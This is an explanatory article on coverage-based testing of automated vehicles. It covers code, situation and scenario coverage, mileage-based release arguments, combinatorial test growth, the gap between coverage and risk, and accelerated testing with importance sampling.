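# Coverage-based testing of automated vehicles in industry: scale, cost and release decisions

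## What coverage means and how a vehicle is released

In coverage-based testing, engineers judge a test campaign by how much of a defined space it has exercised. The space may be the lines of a program, the entries in a requirements document or the traffic situations a vehicle can meet. Aviation software engineers have long worked this way. Over the past decade or so, researchers have applied the idea to automated vehicles, where manufacturers need a way to tell when they have tested enough.

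An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human supervising it. These systems are Levels 3 to 5 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, whose vocabulary most of the industry uses. At Levels 1 and 2, the system only assists a driver, who has to keep watching the road. The stated limits are called the operational design domain (ODD) and cover the road types, speeds, weather and places for which engineers designed the system. A robotaxi that serves a whole city at night and in rain has a wider ODD than a motorway pilot for dry daylight.

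Manufacturers test driver assistance systems by driving a great many kilometres and looking at what goes wrong. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argue in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that this is not economically acceptable at higher levels of automation, where the distances become too long. With coverage, testing stops when the tests have exercised everything on a list, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what the list should contain.

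### Coverage of code

Every coverage figure is a fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required items that the tests have exercised}}{\text{all required items}}$$

The coverage criterion is the rule that specifies the required items. A project may also set a coverage target, the figure it must reach before testing can stop or a release can proceed. Neither defines how to write a test. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for people who develop or certify aircraft software, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist that engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure how much of the code the tests reached. Unreached code indicates a gap in the tests or the requirements, or code that no requirement calls for.

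Structural coverage is measured on the program itself. The weakest criterion in common use is statement coverage, the share of executable statements that have run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a two-line program whose first line should act only if x is greater than 1 *and* y equals 0. A single test with x at 2 and y at 0 runs every statement, but it would also do so, with the same result, if the programmer had typed *or* instead of *and*.

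Branch coverage requires tests to make each branch point in the program go both ways. Aviation guidance uses a near-equivalent called decision coverage. If a function brakes when either the radar or the camera reports an obstacle, two tests are enough for full branch coverage: one in which only the radar reports an obstacle and one in which neither does. A program that ignored the camera would pass both tests.

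Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The brake function therefore needs a third test in which only the camera reports an obstacle. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne units. Four-fifths had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while exhaustive testing needs almost 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

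### Coverage of requirements, situations and scenarios

Structural coverage cannot reveal missing code. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary delivery robot that steers off the road to avoid a pile-up. It drives onto snow-covered grass and slides towards a crowd of children because its software does not account for snow. Its developers could have run every line of that software in testing and still missed the problem. They could also have missed it with full requirements coverage, which means checking every written requirement against its acceptance criterion, because no requirement mentioned snow.

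Alexander and colleagues propose measuring situation coverage, the share of a defined space of circumstances in which testers have placed the vehicle. These circumstances may be external, such as rain or a parked car in the lane, or internal, such as a sticking wheel. Scenario coverage is the tested share of a defined set or parameter space of traffic events that unfold over time, such as lane changes and cut-ins. The boundary between the two is not sharp. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) adopts earlier definitions in which a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, a situation is the part of that snapshot that matters to the vehicle's next decision given its goals, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes.

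Researchers have not always made clear which coverage criterion they used. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) reviewed 26 studies, published up to August 2019, that tested autonomous vehicles or robots by coverage. Twelve used requirements coverage, eight scenario coverage and six situation coverage. In 12 of the 26, the reviewers had to infer the criterion because the original researchers had not named one. All but three studies used only simulation. Newer work, such as *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), still discusses coverage in terms of the same three criteria.

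Situation coverage depends on which cases the tester chooses to count. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a simulated town where roads may leave a junction in four directions, which gives 15 junction shapes, and where the vehicle may meet a car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle or a pedestrian. If it must meet each road user once and each junction shape once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. If it must meet each road user at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. A test campaign could cover all 19 without the vehicle ever meeting a heavy goods vehicle at a T-junction. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) uses 216 cases, obtained by dividing three distances into six levels each. It uses those distances mostly because they were easy to implement, and it describes the six levels as arbitrary.

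Any such scheme relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the vehicle will behave alike, or at least fail alike, in all the situations grouped in the same box. That assumption may be false. They describe a vehicle that turns at the same moment as a lorry without allowing for the time the lorry needs to clear the junction, and they concede that a tester could cover all sixty boxes without ever producing that clash. They think a criterion is convincing only if some theory or past experience supports the way it divides up situations.

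### From a sentence to a test

Menzel and colleagues defined the three levels of detail at which most of the field now describes traffic scenarios. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary but agreed words, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle on a two-lane motorway". Safety experts can discuss it early in a project. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameter ranges, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a gap of 5 to 50 metres, and may include how often each value occurs in real traffic. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so that a simulator or a test driver can run it. Since the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones.

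Some authors add a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which formally specifies what must happen but not how. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane. Software then works out trajectories that meet these conditions.

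A concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has pass/fail criteria, a distinction that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the standard ISO/PAS 21448. For the cut-in, the criteria might be no contact and no braking harder than a stated limit. Analysts can also start from recorded drives, picking out concrete scenarios and assigning each to an existing logical scenario or creating a new one for it, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a car manufacturer instead used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

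If the cut-in has three parameters (own speed, gap, and the other car's speed) and each can take ten values, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 concrete scenarios. There are also 300 value pairs, since the three parameters form three pairs and each pair has 100 combinations of values. In t-way testing, engineers choose tests so that every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. The US standards institute NIST publishes tables of such test sets, known as covering arrays. For t = 2, the cut-in needs only 100 tests. To build them, engineers can number each parameter's values 0 to 9, run through all 100 pairings of own speed i and gap j, and give the other car's speed the last digit of i + j. Any two of the three numbers then determine the third, so each value pair appears exactly once.

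| Test set for the cut-in | Tests | Single values (30) | Value pairs (300) | Combinations (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parameters at 0, then all at 1, and so on to 9 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Every speed with every gap, other car's speed fixed | 100 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| The set built from i, j and the last digit of i + j | 100 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Every combination | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

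A manufacturer could truthfully report 100% coverage after ten tests, or 10% after a hundred much better ones, depending on the criterion. Even "pairwise coverage" can be measured in more than one way. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues score the same four tests of a program with four on/off inputs in two ways. The tests cover every combination of values for only two of the six pairs of inputs, which gives 33%, but they cover 19 of the 24 individual value pairs, which gives 79%. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningless unless the criterion is stated. It also doesn't show what the criterion left out. The cut-in scenario omits rain and road curvature, and each further parameter with ten values would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

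The same thing happens with real data. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines whether the scenarios that a developer has collected from recorded driving cover an ODD, which is a step before testing. The method labels each scenario with tags that describe the ODD, pairs every tag with every scenario category, and counts the scenarios in each pair. A pair with n scenarios or more scores 1, and a pair with fewer scores its count divided by n, so at n = 10 a pair with four scenarios scores 0.4. Coverage is the average score over all pairs, so it reaches 100% when every tag appears at least n times in every category. On more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% at n = 10 and fell for large n. But the tags described the types, positions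 and movements of nearby vehicles, and none concerned weather or light. A second metric, the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario, was about 75%. Adding one category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise it to 100% without any new data.

The ODD does not supply the list by itself either, because it describes where a system may drive but not what the system must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, note this in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. They suggest 21 behaviours as a starting point, with conditions and measures attached, such as a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. They offer the list as an illustration and do not claim it is complete. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments today are simpler and consider one factor at a time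 or the interactions of two or three.

### One software version on its way to release

Suppose a manufacturer changes its software so that its motorway pilot reacts earlier to cut-ins. Details differ between companies, but the new version goes through roughly these steps.

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, developers first describe the function and its surroundings, then analyse hazards. They rate each hazardous event by severity, by exposure (how often the situation occurs in driving), and by how well the people involved could still control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers then turn a functional requirement such as "keep a safe distance after a cut-in" into a technical one in metres, and the functional scenario into a logical one with parameter ranges. As programmers write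 the code, they test its units and measure structural coverage. According to the tool vendor Synopsys, the standard highly recommends MC/DC for this at ASIL D.

Next come X-in-the-loop tests, in which part of the vehicle is real and a simulator supplies the rest. The part under test may be a model of the function, the actual software, the software on its target hardware, or a whole vehicle. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) explains that starting with these tests lets engineers test before prototypes exist, run faster than real time, reuse their models and avoid endangering anyone. These tests also help with coverage, because nobody could stage thousands of cut-ins with real cars for each software version.

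The results are only as reliable as the models. A simple model of vehicle dynamics may be accurate enough for gentle braking but not for an emergency swerve, so Steimle and colleagues propose matching each test case to a specific test bench and configuration. They found that experts usually made this choice manually, then checked it by visually comparing graphs of simulated and measured data. A scenario tested on an unsuitable bench still counts toward the coverage percentage.

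On the proving ground, engineers repeat a selection of the concrete scenarios with a real vehicle and usually soft dummy targets, and use the measurements to check the simulation. They then test the version on public roads with a safety driver on board. Testers cannot arrange a particular cut-in there, but they encounter situations that nobody had listed, and the recordings can be used to create new logical scenarios for the earlier stages. The German research project PEGASUS, whose terms are used in much of this field, also planned its tests to move from simulation to the proving ground and then to the field.

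Finally, the manufacturer decides whether to release the version to customers or, for a robotaxi, to run it without a safety driver. This decision is often based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For safety cases under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, researchers at the University of York list formal analysis, functional and structural testing, closed-course testing and public-road testing as the evidence to combine. Coverage figures are part of that evidence. If a test fails late in the process, the engineers change the software and repeat some or all of the process with the new version.

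Several companies usually share the work. A supplier may build the radar, the brake controller or the perception software and test it against the manufacturer's specification, while the manufacturer integrates the parts, tests the vehicle and decides on its release. Under ISO 26262, the supplier and manufacturer record who does what in a development interface agreement, a topic in Synopsys' *Meeting ISO 26262 Software Standards*. If a supplier keeps its source code to itself, only it can measure that code's structural coverage, while the manufacturer is responsible for scenario coverage of the whole vehicle, so possibly no one sees both in full. Some robotaxi developers instead buy vehicles from a manufacturer and decide themselves when their software may drive alone.

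Whether anyone outside the company must approve a release depends on the country. Under type approval, used in the European Union and many other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, a government authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. A working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe has proposed a framework for automated driving that includes virtual, track and road tests. De Gelder and colleagues read it as requiring test scenarios that adequately cover the ODD. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls, although some states also require permits for driverless operation. A manufacturer selling in Europe therefore has to justify its coverage figure to an outside assessor before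 the first sale, whereas in the United States it mainly has to justify the figure to its own management and, after a crash, perhaps to a court.

### Faults, and danger without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, either systematic ones such as programming errors or random hardware ones such as a failing memory chip. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

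The cut-in shows the difference. If the new version brakes late because a programmer swapped a plus for a minus, tests that check each requirement and reach each branch have a fair chance of exposing the error. But if it brakes late because the perception software needs an extra half-second to recognise a motorcycle in heavy spray, no line of code is wrong and no chip has failed. Tests could reach 100% MC/DC without including that road condition, and so miss the problem.

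Under ISO 26262, coverage concerns whether tests have exercised every requirement and every part of the implementation. Both lists are finite, and a tool can count the parts of the implementation. Coverage under ISO 21448 concerns the conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour, which cannot be listed exhaustively. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Developers have to find unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce their number, but they cannot calculate what fraction they have covered because the total is unknown.

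A typical neural network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can execute nearly all of its statements, and full statement coverage is almost no evidence of what the network has learned. Shinde and colleagues point to a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, for weaknesses of AI components that the other two standards don't cover. As learned models do more of the driving, safety cases have to rely more on coverage of situations and scenarios, which people must list themselves.

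## How many miles and how many tests

A manufacturer could drive each new version on public roads until its record justifies release, without needing a list of situations to test. Ordinary traffic would supply the situations in the proportions in which customers will meet them. The best-known calculation of how far the vehicles would have to drive is in *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, which the US policy institute RAND published in 2016.

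### The mileage argument

Suppose that an ADS has the same small chance F of a fatal failure on every mile, and that what happens on one mile has no influence on the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, the tester drives so far that a vehicle failing at rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

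$$(1-F)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{F}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is tiny. At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so the tester needs about three times the average distance between failures. US traffic in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles, so the required distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. The death rate has since risen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which reduces the required distance to about 224 million miles.

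The 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. An ADS as safe as the human average would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and it would have to be about 4.3 times safer to have an even chance.

In Germany, the Federal Statistical Office counted 3,375 fatal accidents in 2012 over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one for every 210 million kilometres. An ADS twice as safe would need roughly 2 billion test kilometres for an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer than this average, and would probably have four or five fatal accidents along the way. A motorway pilot would need more than 6 billion kilometres, because fatal accidents on motorways are rarer, at one for every 662 million kilometres.

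Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far the fleet must drive to measure a failure rate to within 20%, which takes 96 observed failures, and how far it must drive to show that an ADS is 20% better than human drivers. Their answers, all at 95% confidence, depend heavily on which kind of failure the tester counts.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
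|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage for deaths in the last row would take the hundred cars about 500 years to drive. If the ADS were only 5% better than people, it would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. But the same fleet could cover 1.6 million miles in a month. Test driving therefore can't prove a claim about deaths in a practical amount of time, but a large developer could drive enough to support claims about ordinary crashes. However, the human crash and injury rates used for comparison are uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of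 crashes are missing from the records.

### What happens when the software changes

The rate F belongs to one software version in one set of conditions. If the manufacturer changes how its motorway pilot reacts to cut-ins, the miles already driven are evidence about the old version, and the new one could be better or worse. A developer who released a version every two months and restarted the count each time would need about 7,500 cars driving round the clock to reach 275 million miles before each release. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, give this as a reason to look for more structured methods. The robotaxi operator Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but with more than one software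 version.

Starting testing from zero after a software change is probably too strict, since most of the software stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a method called conservative Bayesian inference for such cases. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 80% sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000". Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test results. It can also use a belief about how the failure rate after a change compares with the rate before it.

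*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a vehicle tested in winter later drives the same city in summer. The assessor holds the 80% belief for both seasons and is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the failure probability per scenario is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and more winter driving would add little.

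That is an unfavourable trade-off, and it applies to a change of season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to handle, because weather statistics can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter, but there are no comparable statistics to show that a new software version is no worse than the old one.

### The growth of combinations

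Scenario testing skips the uneventful miles, but the number of possible tests grows very fast with the number of parameters. A cut-in might have five, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap, the time the other car takes to change lane and the grip of the road. If each can take 30 values, which for a speed range of 80 to 130 km/h means steps of about 1.7 km/h, there are 30⁵ = 24.3 million concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, run in real time, they would take 202,500 machine-hours, or about 23 years on one machine.

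A thousand machines in parallel would finish the cut-in grid in eight and a half days, but the cut-in is only one of many logical scenarios in a motorway pilot's ODD. With 200 such scenarios, the total would be 40.5 million machine-hours, and the thousand machines would take 4.6 years to test one software version. RAND's 275 million miles at 25 mph amount to 11 million vehicle-hours, so the full grid would take nearly four times as many hours as the drive it was meant to replace, though a machine-hour is much cheaper and a simulator may run faster than real time.

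Testing only t-way combinations requires far fewer tests. Any two parameters have 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of those pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 900 tests. In general the minimum is 30ᵗ, although the covering arrays engineers generate are often somewhat larger.

| Test set covers every combination of | Minimum tests | One logical scenario on one machine | 200 logical scenarios on 1,000 machines |
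|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2 parameters | 900 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Any 3 parameters | 27,000 | 225 hours | 45 hours |
| Any 4 parameters | 810,000 | 6,750 hours | 56 days |
| All 5 parameters | 24.3 million | 202,500 hours | 4.6 years |

A sixth parameter would multiply the full grid by 30, to 729 million tests, but the minimum needed to cover all pairs would stay at 900. Pairwise testing of every version is therefore practical at almost any scale, and the main question is how much it misses.

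Whether the tests find a three-parameter failure depends on how many value combinations trigger it. A set of 900 tests that contains every pair of values exactly once includes 900 of the 27,000 value combinations of any three parameters. If the ADS fails at only one of those combinations, the set has a one-in-thirty chance of including it. A physical failure is more likely to extend over a range of values. If it occurs across six neighbouring values of each of the three parameters, it covers 216 combinations, and the 900 tests hit it about seven times on average. If it extends over only two neighbouring values of each, the average falls to 0.27 hits and the set will probably miss it.

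The choice of 30 values is arbitrary too. With steps half as large, each parameter has 60 values, the full grid grows 32-fold, and the 900 tests that covered every pair now cover a quarter of the pairs, though the tests and the vehicle are the same. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list this arbitrariness among the reasons coverage does not yet provide a credible rule for when to stop testing.

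### Why coverage is not risk

Suppose the manufacturer runs every test on its list anyway. Zhao and colleagues point out that even at 100% coverage the chance of a crash is still unknown. They define the quantity of interest as the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. If engineers group the scenarios into situations, it becomes a sum:

$$\text{risk}=\sum_i p_i\,f_i$$

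Here pᵢ is the exposure to situation i, the share of real scenarios that belong to it, and fᵢ is the probability that the vehicle fails when it occurs. A coverage figure includes neither number. It counts each situation as one item, whether the vehicle meets it hourly or once in ten years, and one passed test is weak evidence about fᵢ.

In an invented example for the motorway pilot, 95% of cut-ins happen on dry roads, 4.9% happen in rain, and 0.1% involve a motorcycle in heavy spray. The vehicle fails once in 10 million dry cut-ins, once in a million rainy ones and once in a thousand with the motorcycle. Per million cut-ins, that makes 0.095, 0.049 and 1 expected failures, so the motorcycle accounts for 87% of the risk. One test of each situation gives 100% coverage, and the vehicle will almost certainly pass all three. If nobody had thought of the motorcycle, testing the other two situations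 would still give 100% coverage, and the calculated risk would be about an eighth of the true one. An unlisted situation is left out of both the risk calculation and the coverage fraction, so neither figure shows that it is missing.

Counting the faults that tests uncover does not solve the problem, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Testing difficult scenarios may uncover many such faults, but fixing them could improve safety less than fixing a few faults that each cause a failure every five years. Driving on public roads finds faults roughly in proportion to how often they cause failures. In software-testing terms, Zhao and colleagues treat road driving as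 random sampling from real operation, and scenario-based testing as dividing the input space into parts and sampling each. They associate road driving with acceptance and scenario-based testing with debugging, but argue that neither is always more effective. They also think scenario tests can support an estimate of risk, provided that testers assign exposures to the logical scenarios and to the parameter values inside them.

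Ignoring exposure can mislead even when the list is complete. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 900 dogs and 100 cats. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that combinatorial test selection is not enough for learned systems, because it does not account for how often things occur. He proposes attaching probabilities to a formal description of the ODD, drawing tests in those proportions, and deriving the number of tests from a target failure rate and a significance level. The worked example is an automatic train. Applying the method to road vehicles would require estimating how often darkness, spray and a motorcycle coincide, and there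 is little data on this.

### Rare situations and incomplete catalogues

If a situation occurs on average once every M kilometres, the chance that it is absent from n kilometres of recordings is about e^(−n/M). The German motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues analysed cover a little over 40,000 kilometres. A situation that occurs on average once every 100,000 kilometres has about a 67% chance of being absent from them. The catalogue's 100% tag coverage would not show that it was missing.

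Ecologists counting species have a similar problem, and a simple estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing helps with it. The chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If analysts sort 10,000 recorded scenarios into types and 40 types occur only once, about one future scenario in 250 will be of a type missing from the catalogue. The estimate does not measure how dangerous those types are. It also assumes that future driving resembles the recordings, and it depends on how finely the analysts divide the types.

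Researchers on automated driving have tried several measures of their own. De Gelder and colleagues mention one by Hauer and others that estimates how many scenario types testing has not yet addressed. Another tracks the expected error in the estimated distribution of scenario parameters, which never reaches zero, so the measure never reaches 100%. A third counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in the data, but it gives no percentage because nobody knows the total number. De Gelder and colleagues' own metrics look for gaps inside the recordings. One measures the share of relevant nearby vehicles that take part in at least one scenario. A stricter version checks whether the vehicle took part while it was near, so it would flag a lorry that drove alongside for ten seconds but counted as part of a scenario only once it was far ahead. These metrics can reveal a missing category in the data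 but not an event that nobody recorded, and de Gelder and colleagues leave the completeness of the data itself to future research.

Schallau and colleagues look for scenario classes that are missing from recorded test drives. They split each drive into segments, such as the stretch around one junction, and write each feature as a logical formula that software can check. The formulas might test whether the vehicle turned left, whether there was oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian was crossing. A formula can also require that a condition holds for most of a segment, which helps with imperfect field data. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ scenario classes, so if a database contains only a left turn with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing, it covers one of the eight classes these three features give, or 12.5%. Where one feature depends on another, as overtaking depends on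 having a second lane, the engineers arrange the features in a tree so that impossible classes do not count.

A list of the classes that could occur but have not is useful because test engineers can build tests for them. Schallau and colleagues tried producing such a list for urban drives in a randomised simulation. However, twenty independent features already make more than a million classes, and the list will omit the snow-covered grass that the imaginary delivery robot failed on unless somebody has written a formula for snow.

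Another approach is to derive the ODD from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because ODDs written by experts are often incomplete. The method treats each recorded operating condition as a point and counts a new condition as inside the ODD if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. It was tested on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case. A condition unlike any recorded is outside the ODD by default, which is safer than overlooking it, but a car on a motorway would still have to detect that it had left the ODD and respond appropriately.

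### Accelerated testing

RAND's distances assume that test vehicles take traffic as it comes. In accelerated testing, engineers make dangerous events far more common than they are on the road and correct for this afterwards. The usual correction is called importance sampling:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In this formula, μ̂ is the estimated crash rate, I(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that scenario in natural traffic, and q is its probability in the test. Suppose that one cut-in in a million is dangerous and that the ADS crashes in 30% of the dangerous ones. In natural traffic, a tester would need about 320 million cut-ins to see the 96 crashes required to estimate the rate to within 20%. If the simulator makes one cut-in in a hundred dangerous, the tester needs about 32,000 cut-ins to see 96 crashes. Each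 simulated crash then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, because the test made dangerous cut-ins 10,000 times more common.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to whole traffic scenes. Simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and make an aggressive move only at moments a learning algorithm selects, and the crash-rate estimate remains unbiased. Feng, Henry Liu and others published a further version in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the virtual drivers only on the safety-critical moments in traffic data and discarded the long stretches of ordinary driving, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). They then put a real automated car among these virtual vehicles on an urban test track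 in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti.

The university reports a 99.99% cut in test miles, a factor of ten thousand, and also describes the process as "thousands of times" faster. Its headline gives a factor of one thousand for time and cost. Even the smallest of these reductions would greatly change the mileage argument. A 99.99% cut would reduce RAND's figure of 275 million miles to 27,500, which one car could drive in about 46 days. A manufacturer could repeat that test for every software version.

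The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on p, the model of natural traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a later study in the same line, defines the crash rate as a probability over natural traffic, so any error in the model carries over into the result. If a dangerous manoeuvre is three times as common as the model assumes, its contribution to the estimated crash rate will be a third of what it should be, however many tests the engineers run. Engineers also have the least data on these manoeuvres, because they are rare.

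Another difficulty is variance. If the test makes some dangerous event less common than it is on the road, one crash of that kind gets a very large weight, and the result depends heavily on whether it happened to occur. In a scene with many road users, the ratio p/q is a product over many successive actions, which makes extreme weights more likely. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports severe inefficiency in complex scenes for this reason, and notes that many existing methods handle only short segments with few moving objects. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) adds that importance sampling may not converge on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited. The 2023 study addresses the problem of complex scenes by handling full traffic, but it tests mainly how the car reacts to other drivers.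 Tests with virtual vehicles cannot show whether the car's cameras and radar would recognise a real motorcycle in spray.

In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose test cases directly from recorded human driving, which avoids modelling traffic. From 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes in a large US study, their algorithm picks 118 cases spread across the unusual situations, then weights them to match the distribution of the whole pool. The five established selection methods they compared either missed the rare cases or gave them too much weight. The test produces a single score, and 2.5 means that the ADS is 2.5 times as likely to crash as a human driver.

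With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the weights. If all 118 cases counted equally, a perfect score would show only that the ADS fails in fewer than about 2.5% of such segments, which is no use as a safety claim. Qian and colleagues also left out single-vehicle crashes, such as a car sliding off an icy bend, partly because the radar data could not describe them and partly because they expect an ADS to avoid the human errors behind most of them.

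### Inputs that the formulas do not supply

Some of the disagreement about these numbers is about standards of proof. At 99% confidence, RAND's 275 million miles become 422 million. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, they fall to 64 million. The human benchmark is equally unsettled. The US death rate includes motorcycles, whose rate is about twenty times the average, and leaving them out would lower the human figure and raise the number of miles required. The rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose again. Whether an ADS should match the average driver or be several times safer before release is a decision for regulators and the public. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even with new test methods, so they recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence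 comes in.

For scenario testing, the most important unknown is how large the failure regions are. Nine hundred pairwise tests are ample if an ADS fails across wide ranges of speed and gap, but nearly useless if it fails at isolated points. No one can derive the size of these regions from the number of parameters. Testers have to run the different test sets on systems with known failures and count how many each set finds.

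## Experiments on whether coverage finds failures

Comparisons of this kind are scarce, especially in the early literature. Tahir and Alexander scored the 26 studies in their review on six quality questions. On average, the studies did well at stating their goals, describing their technique and explaining its context, but scored lower on discussing limitations, on rigour, and on whether the technique would be practical for industry ("Does it scale?"). The reviewers also wanted more hardware tests, because nearly all the studies relied on simulators, which were generally of low fidelity.

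To show that coverage finds failures, an experiment needs a system that fails in known ways, another method of choosing tests for comparison, and the same testing budget for both methods. The result also depends on what the researchers count as a failure, which ranges from a simulated crash to a misclassified image.

### Code coverage of driving software

Outside researchers have been able to measure structural coverage on complete driving software because two driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, are open source. *DriveFuzz* (2022) tested Autoware for six hours with a tool that repeatedly alters simulated driving scenarios to find misbehaviour, and recorded code coverage throughout. Coverage quickly levelled off at about 32%, but the vehicle still collided and broke speed limits in scenarios run long afterwards.

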